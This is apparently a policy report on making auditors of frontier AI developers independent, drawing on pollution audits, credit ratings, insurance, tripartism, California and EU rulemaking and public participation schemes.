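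Most auditors care about more than money, and few would knowingly hide a serious danger. But AI test results are often ambiguous, and an auditor who wants to keep a client may sincerely prefer the reassuring interpretation.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published their findings in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

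The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually within weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

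Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny particles that damage the lungs, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

Some auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator could close them.

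The experiment changed several things together, so its results don't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks or the new pay. Back-checks would also be harder for AI, because two competent teams could test the same model for dangerous abilities and disagree in good faith, whereas two inspectors who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. A public authority would have to specify some tests precisely enough for a second team to repeat them.

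### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They originally charged investors for ratings, but in the 1970s the main American agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched before Standard & Poor's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

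Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, but *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) suggests that many later ones were. It examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, a type of investment built from pools of loans and bonds that was central to the 2008 financial crisis. A leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger share of an investment than its own model supported. The investments that benefited most from these adjustments later had the most severe downgrades.

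In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to some structured financial products. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the Commission never set up the board. Legislators who want random assignment for AI auditors should expect similar resistance.

The auditing of company accounts gives some support to the view that developers can keep hiring their own auditors. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Both companies collapsed after Enron's accounts turned out to be misleading. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

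Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom were in countries that did not let the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect them. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to report weak financial controls or doubts about a company's survival. The companies still paid these auditors, so inspection seems to help even when the client controls the fee. However, the countries may have differed in other ways, and financial accounting has much more settled standards than AI safety.

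### Who controls the AI auditors

The table compares the main AI arrangements with Gujarat's experiment. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government authorises to check AI developers.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, by lot | A central pool | The regulator | The regulator |
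| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | A committee of the developer's board | The developer's board |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Varies; Anthropic pays Accenture | Developer; sometimes the public, after cuts | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act: yearly auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer; officials and the public see redacted copies | Developer; officials can sue over breaches |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time; the public sees a redacted copy | Commerce Department, which can stop a model in an emergency |
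| Connecticut's IVO pilot | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer | Courts, if the developer relies on its certificate | Courts |
| California's AB 1405: registered auditors | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; the state can remove a bad auditor |
| California's SB 813: IVOs | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer; courts, in a lawsuit | Courts; the state can withdraw an IVO's status |

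Developers choose the auditor in every AI arrangement. The arrangements differ more in whether a public authority learns what the auditor found, and the Accord is the weakest on this point. In the model, the Accord's *p* is low because almost nobody outside the company could discover a bad audit.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months or years, which makes it harder for the company to hide problems by preparing for an inspection. But a long contract also gives the evaluator more to lose. If Accenture makes a 10% profit on its reported $1 billion, five-year contract with Anthropic and has four years left, its future profit is $80 million. With *q* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.05, as before, honesty would be more profitable only if hiding a failure would cost Accenture more than $800 million.

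Anthropic might be reluctant to dismiss an evaluator, since a public dismissal would embarrass it. But Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so it may want to protect that business as well as the evaluation contract. Non-profit evaluators can depend on developers too. METR has traditionally declined payment from developers for evaluating their models, but it still needs them to grant access.

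A contract that the developer couldn't end early without a regulator's approval would reduce *q* with little downside. The evaluator could also have a duty to tell the regulator about serious failures, so that it would no longer have to keep quiet about them to stay on good terms with the developer.

### California's two laws

California's SB 813 is now law, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* incorrectly reports that it failed. According to the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the governor approved it on 9 September. It is Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes.

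SB 813 lost its most controversial part before it became law. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage if a private body had certified their model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case.

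SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. An IVO may take money from the developer it assesses, at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This prevents the most direct kind of bribe, but a developer that dislikes an honest report can still hire a different IVO the next year. Developers also don't have to hire an IVO at all. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, which could at least expose growing dependence on one client.

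The companion law, AB 1405, covers audits of the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct these audits. Auditors may not check their own work, and anyone who recently worked on the matter being audited must wait 12 months before auditing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law also protects an audit firm's employees if they report misconduct to the state.

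Legislators were more lenient about auditors going to work for the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or negotiating such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join OpenAI can therefore write a favorable report and apply once the audit ends. The prospect of a well-paid job is also part of *V*, and random assignment wouldn't remove it.

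Both laws could help create a profession with common standards and a public record of its members. But the state will mostly learn about bad audits through complaints, because the audit report goes to the client.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious scheme is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors that would require two kinds of checks. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

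Developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would hire an auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough, which would make it harder for a company to pass by promising very little. It would also cover models used only internally. The Commerce Department would license IVOs after checking that they were independent of the AI industry.

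At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

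These rules improve the auditor's incentives in two ways. The department could order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. It would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model that the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The IVO could keep its licence if it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. So the penalty would fall mainly on IVOs that missed or hid a failure.

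But the developer would still choose the IVO and could presumably replace it later. The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection is reasonable, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm and few would accept the work without it. But it means *L* would consist mostly of the licence and the firm's reputation.

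The bill also defines acceptable safety as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to make the unusually difficult judgement of how much danger the public should accept for a given benefit, and a company hired by the developer seems a poor choice for that. Congress or the department could instead set a maximum acceptable risk and let IVOs check whether developers stayed below it.

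BillTrack50 says the bill would override state laws that impose new auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on AI developers. If Congress passed the bill with a weak IVO scheme, states could have trouble adding a stronger one.

### What random assignment would take

Congress could bring the FRONTIER Act much closer to Gujarat's experiment by having the Commerce Department choose an IVO for each developer by lot and pay it from a fund to which all the largest developers contribute. The department would already collect fees from developers to run a register of them. A three-year term with no immediate renewal would give each IVO time to understand its developer but no reason to please the company in the hope of being chosen again.

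Few organisations can test frontier models, so the draw might include only three or four. It could also assign an IVO that specialised in biological weapons to a developer whose main risk was cyberattacks. The bill already lets IVOs subcontract work to specialists, which would help. Developers might worry about showing secrets to a firm that would examine a rival three years later, but accountants already manage this risk with confidentiality rules.

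Some conflict would remain because the developers would still provide the money. No single developer could punish an IVO for a harsh report, but together they could lobby to cut the fees or weaken the licence conditions. If they did so openly, though, the public could judge their arguments.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield has argued for years that private regulators could do more than audit. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which she wrote with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators. Governments would supervise the regulators and revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

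A private regulator could pay enough to hire people away from AI companies and change its tests within weeks when a new danger appeared. If one regulator relied on embedded inspectors and another on automated monitoring, the government could compare the results. Ball's voluntary version of private regulation, which he wrote while a fellow at Fathom, came from a similar doubt that a central agency could keep up.

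Competition among auditors could also make them lenient. The rating agency Fitch grew rapidly in the late 1990s and early 2000s, giving Moody's and Standard & Poor's a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that the two older agencies' ratings then rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Borrowers had more agencies to choose from, and an agency that gave harsh ratings could lose their business.

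Hadfield proposes that the government license the regulators and check their results. This should work when failures are frequent, such as when an AI system gives customers bad financial advice, but it works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator approves models that carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. There is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens in ten years, in which case the lax regulator will have the same record as a careful one, probably with lower prices and happier clients. The government would have to examine how the regulators worked, which requires some of the scarce expertise that the market was supposed to replace, though it would still need fewer experts than if it did all the work itself.

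Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* partly accepts this. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory where the danger is catastrophic, but thinks a competitive market fits the voluntary part of the system more naturally. The concession is sensible because a company choosing a verifier for a customer-service product has customers who may notice poor quality, while the possible victims of a catastrophe have no say in which verifier a developer hires.

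### Insurance as oversight

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An IVO that approves a dangerous model may lose its licence, but an insurer that does so has to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial stake in assessing the model correctly. Another of the institute's posts explains that insurers profit when their clients have fewer accidents, and gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and use devices to monitor driving.

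An insurer's incentive to find faults depends heavily on the size of the policy. Suppose a fault adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that causes $10 billion in damage. An insurer that covers all of it expects to lose an extra $10 million a year, so it has a strong reason to find the fault and insist on a repair. If the policy pays at most $500 million, the extra expected loss is only $500,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of looking. No private insurer could hold enough money to pay for a disaster that kills millions of people.

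If developers are not legally responsible for some kind of harm, their insurers will not have to pay for it and will have no financial reason to prevent it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. This makes mandatory insurance hard to combine with proposals like Ball's, which reward certified developers with protection from lawsuits, because insurers have less at stake the more protection a certificate gives.

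Insurers also know little about AI risks. They usually set prices from past losses, and there is no such record for catastrophic AI accidents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a national database of AI incidents to provide some of the missing data. It also recommends that Congress prepare government support for losses too large for private insurers, as it did for nuclear power. That could persuade insurers to enter the market, but they would have less reason to prevent losses that taxpayers would cover.

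Trout, who works for an AI insurer, acknowledges that insurance can make a company more careless, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Critics have also found insurers that set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout thinks insurance will still reduce risk if legislators design the requirement carefully. He would prohibit developers from insuring only through a company of their own, since they would just be moving their own money around. He prefers a single insurer that the developers own jointly, because each would lose money if another had a disaster, and no rival insurer could win customers by offering laxer terms.

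A developer pays its insurer just as it pays an IVO, and an insurer could collect premiums for many years before a catastrophe exposed its mistakes. By then, the executives who earned bonuses in those years might have left. So insurers need supervision too, including rules on how much money they hold in reserve. But an insurer that finds a fault has less reason than an auditor to stay silent for fear of losing the client, because it can raise the premium instead.

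Insurers and IVOs could also work together, and CSIS recommends licensing IVOs partly to help insurers. If the insurer chose and paid the IVO, the IVO would be working for a company that loses money when the IVO misses a danger. This arrangement would suit harms that courts can trace to a developer and insurers can afford to cover, such as a cyberattack that costs businesses $1 billion. For disasters too large to insure, a public authority would still need to assign the verifiers and repeat some of their tests.

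## Who else should help write the rules, and how

Before auditors and insurers can check whether a developer meets a norm, somebody has to decide what the norm is, for example how much a model may add to the risk of a biological attack, or how soon a developer must report a break-in. At present, developers, officials and legislators make most of these decisions. There are two arguments for involving more people, and they are often arguments for involving different people.

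One argument for including people from outside AI companies is that they have useful knowledge. A hospital's computer manager knows what happens on a ward when an AI system stops working at night, a trial lawyer knows which wording a court can enforce, and an air accident investigator knows what makes people willing to report their own mistakes. The other argument is that fairness requires giving people who bear a risk a say in how much of it is acceptable, even if they have no idea how the model works.

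A developer could satisfy the knowledge argument by hiring the hospital manager, but not the fairness argument, because she can't accept a risk on her patients' behalf.

### Expertise and consent

People outside a technical field can learn enough to help improve its rules, though AI companies often object that outsiders don't understand the technology. AIDS patients faced the same objection in the 1980s. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how activists, most of them without scientific training, taught themselves how drug trials worked. They pointed out that strict entry rules led desperate patients to lie about the other medicines they were taking, which spoiled the data the rules were supposed to protect. Researchers relaxed some of the rules and gave activists seats on their committees.

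The activists also wanted faster access to unproven drugs, so outsiders don't always ask for more caution. But the activists could learn a lot about the trials from the patients who took part, while outsiders have no similar way to learn about an unreleased AI model.

One objection to the fairness argument is that people already have a say through the legislators they elect. This is a good reason to leave the largest questions to legislatures. But legislatures rarely specify how much risk is acceptable, and neither California's act nor New York's sets a figure. In practice, developers often decide this in their own safety frameworks.

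Britain had a similar gap in nuclear safety. In 1987 Frank Layfield, the inspector who led the public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so the next year and invited comments. The 1992 revision said that no large industrial plant should expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and set a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations.

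Layfield's inquiry took four years from its first hearing to its report, which would be far too slow for deciding how to test an AI model. That delay would matter less when setting a limit on risk, since people's views about an acceptable chance of death don't change with every new model. Wide public discussion is therefore better suited to setting the limit than to designing the tests.

### Tripartism

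Ian Ayres, an economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a more demanding kind of participation in *Tripartism* (1991). They thought that regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by punishing every breach, but that close cooperation makes capture easier. They therefore suggested adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

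Letting public-interest groups see the regulator's files makes capture harder. Suppose a developer would save $100 million if its regulator ignored a breach. If nobody else is watching, the regulator's silence is worth up to $100 million to the developer, which might pursue it through lobbying or the prospect of well-paid jobs for officials. If a public-interest group sees the same file and there is an 80% chance that it would sue and win, the regulator's silence is worth only $20 million, because it would usually fail to protect the developer.

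The group needs all three powers. If it can't see the file, it won't know about the breach. If it has no seat in the negotiations, it may hear about a bad compromise only after the other two parties have agreed to it. If it can't sue, they can ignore it.

But the developer now has a reason to win over the group, because the group's silence is worth the other $80 million. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the group's position contestable. If ten other groups can see the file and compete for the seat, the developer has to win over all of them, and any group that becomes too friendly with the developer gives its rivals an argument for replacing it.

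Contestability is harder to achieve in AI because few groups have the skill to read a safety file, and many of those rely on the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and one of the largest donors to AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic. The groups he supports don't necessarily favour Anthropic, but a rival group with different donors would be a better check on them than one with the same donors. It also matters who awards the seat, because a regulator that chose its own watchdog could choose one that was unlikely to challenge it.

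A third party can also be too aggressive. A campaign group that raises money by fighting AI companies might sue over trivial paperwork, and developers would then tell the regulator as little as possible. Ayres and Braithwaite thought competition for the seat would help against such groups too. That might work if whoever awards the seat values useful compromises as much as victories.

### The EU's code of practice

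The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the largest attempt to involve outsiders in writing norms for frontier AI. The AI Act gives developers broad duties, and the code describes in more detail how to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show some other way of complying. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of obeying the law.

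Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024 to July 2025. More than 1,000 people and organisations asked to take part. The table compares the access that developers and others had. Most of its content comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that used interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. The row on late drafts comes from *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article by a former European Commission official and a policy researcher (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

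| | Developers of general-purpose models | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Just over 30 companies, 15 of them American | About 350 organisations |
| Meetings | Working groups, plus separate workshops with the experts in charge | Working groups; one workshop for civil society, after the third draft |
| Asking questions | Direct discussion in the workshops | Questions submitted beforehand, of which officials usually considered the ten most popular |
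| Records | Attended their own workshops | Reportedly received no minutes of the developers' workshops |
| Late drafts | A few leading US companies saw the newest text | Did not see it at the same time |
| Leverage | Could refuse to sign | Could walk out, as Reporters Without Borders did |

The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained the separate workshops by saying that developers were the code's main addressees. The law supports this, because the AI Act gives developers the leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting one, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out. Talking to the companies that will have to carry out a rule also makes practical sense, but that doesn't explain why other participants couldn't read the minutes.

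Developers also had complaints. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper filed with the German parliament, called the drafts "overly prescriptive" and said that members of civil society were leading the working groups. Other participants did outnumber developers by more than ten to one, but this mattered less because developers could talk to the drafters, while the others had to vote on which questions to send them.

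Resources were unequal too. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process, and they had less than three weeks to comment on the third draft. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), even some who praised the process as inclusive thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Involving so many participants doesn't seem to have caused much delay, since the experts published the final code about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025.

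### What changed between the drafts

Several clauses became weaker between the second draft and the third. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers must assess. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask that assessing it be optional, and the third draft moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration". On copyright, the second draft would have made developers check the legal status of data they got from others, while the third required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

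This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most AI rules, because the request and the text before and after it are all known. It doesn't prove capture, because the experts may have thought the companies were right about the law. The AI Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft worked together, though both could have copied a trade association's text.

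Developers also had leverage that the drafters couldn't give other participants, because the Commission wanted signatures from companies such as Google. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without them the code would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission didn't need to give developers this leverage, since it could approve the code for the whole EU whether or not they signed. Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign.

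The consultants who helped run the process may have had a conflict of interest. Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking a complaint about them to the European Ombudsman. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another belonged to Accenture. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict. The consultants mostly organised meetings, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. Drafters rely on whoever summarises the comments to choose which points to include, so someone without clients among the developers should have done it.

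The companies did not get everything they wanted in the final code. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that developers had won "important concessions" but that legislators had secured protections for fundamental rights and copyright (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). The code also calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, which the industry had resisted. By March 2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a study of language models for German public bodies.

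Participants who think a consultation is mostly for show must choose between staying, which lets the organisers claim their support, and leaving, which may make the text worse. One told the campaigners that officials "get to rubber stamp it" if groups keep taking part, but feared that the minimum standards would fall without them. The same choice may soon arise over technical standards. Civil society organisations hold only 9% of the seats on the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

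### Asking a sample of the public

Organised groups can't fully satisfy the fairness argument, because most people don't belong to one. An alternative is to ask a sample of the public. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The sample was roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through an online tool that groups people who vote alike and identifies statements popular across the groups.

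In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues turned the public's most popular statements into a list of principles and trained a small model on it. They report that about half of the public's ideas matched those in Anthropic's own list. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less social bias in tests. People without technical training can therefore produce principles that a company can use.

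The result was not binding. Anthropic did not adopt the public's list for its commercial models, though in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities. Anthropic had also helped choose the question. Participants said how a chatbot should behave, not how dangerous a model Anthropic may release, and the fairness argument is strongest on the second question.

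A government can give a panel more power by promising in advance what it will do with the panel's proposal. In 2004 British Columbia brought together 160 citizens, nearly all chosen by lot, to recommend a voting system, and promised to put their proposal to a referendum. Because of that promise, the government couldn't drop the proposal without a public vote. It won 57.7% of the vote in 2005, just short of the 60% it needed. A legislature could similarly promise to vote on a panel's proposed limit for catastrophic AI risk. The British Columbia panel met for most of a year, which would be acceptable for a limit meant to last a decade.

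### Business users

On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines, all large companies that use AI, launched America's AI Deployer Council. Mills (2026), in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*, reports their complaint that corporate America has "so far been left out of the conversation". The complaint has some basis, because the White House signed its accord with AI companies and not with their customers, although JPMorgan already has access to politicians.

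The council meets this report's definition of external because developers neither employ nor choose its members. It also has knowledge that developers lack. Its adviser, John Bailey, said that AI companies report incidents to regulators but don't have to tell the businesses that use the models, even when those businesses must manage the risk. He also warned that shutting down a model abruptly could create new dangers if companies have built it into critical systems. Regulators should hear this before writing an emergency shutdown rule.

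The same companies would lose money in a shutdown, so they have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of one. The council also wants to promote AI's benefits to a sceptical public, as developers do. It is a useful check on developers over notice of incidents, because their interests differ there. But both may prefer to keep a dangerous AI system running rather than withdraw it, and Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that a regulator gains little from a second expert biased in the same direction. The council's members also poorly represent their employees and customers, who bear some of the risk but have no seats.

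### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 to see whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that arranges private discussions of international problems, then held further talks and published ten principles on 4 December. Participants came from technology companies, government and universities, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The companies included Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

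Developers apparently didn't choose the other participants, so some of them may well count as external. But outsiders can't tell whether they had a real part in the drafting, because the talks were confidential and the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) doesn't explain who proposed or opposed what. It mentions civil society at the palace reception but doesn't make clear whether anyone from civil society helped write the text. The king said he had heard of "robust debate" and some disagreement, and confidentiality may have made it easier for participants to disagree. Publishing the rejected proposals without names would have protected the speakers and still let outsiders see what the companies refused.

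Most of the principles, such as prudence, human accountability and a fair sharing of benefits, are too general to constrain anyone. A more specific passage says that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as The National reported. Another says that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need an international agreement (Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026)).

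Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* reports that the companies signed nothing, and Ditchley says the principles aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep deciding alone what happens. The principles could still be useful if the British government takes the passage on absolute limits to the G20, which it chairs in 2027.

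### What gives participation force

Outside groups' lack of money is the simplest problem to fix. California's utilities commission makes electricity and gas companies pay the reasonable costs of groups that contribute substantially to its decisions on matters such as prices. A similar charge on AI developers could be very small. At 0.01% of revenue, a developer that earns $20 billion a year would pay $2 million, enough for ten analysts at $200,000 each. The California scheme pays groups only after a decision, so they have to fund their own participation first. Paying part of the cost in advance would help small groups. The commission also decides which groups deserve payment, but a separate body could do this instead.

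Giving all participants equal access to information is even easier. The European Commission could have kept its workshops for developers and still sent everyone the minutes and the latest draft on the same day. It reportedly didn't circulate the final copyright text until workshops in July 2025, days before publication (CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*). If a draft depends on secret test results, reviewers with security clearances could read the results on the other participants' behalf.

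Drafters should also have to respond to the comments they receive. When a US agency makes a binding rule, it must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important problem. Nobody has such a duty when developers write a safety framework or when the White House agrees to a voluntary accord. A duty to respond forces drafters to give reasons that opponents can challenge, but it doesn't give participants equal influence. Business comments have tended to influence federal rules more than other comments have.

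That reason matters more if somebody can challenge it. Under the US Clean Air Act, citizens can sue a polluter that breaks its limits, or the federal environmental agency if it neglects a duty required by law. California's act on frontier AI lets only the attorney general sue for penalties, so a public-interest group with proof of a breach can do little if he decides not to act. Legislators could give such groups a narrower right than the one Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, perhaps to seek a court order but not damages. The Clean Air Act generally requires 60 days' notice before a citizen suit, which lets the company fix the problem or the regulator take over the case.
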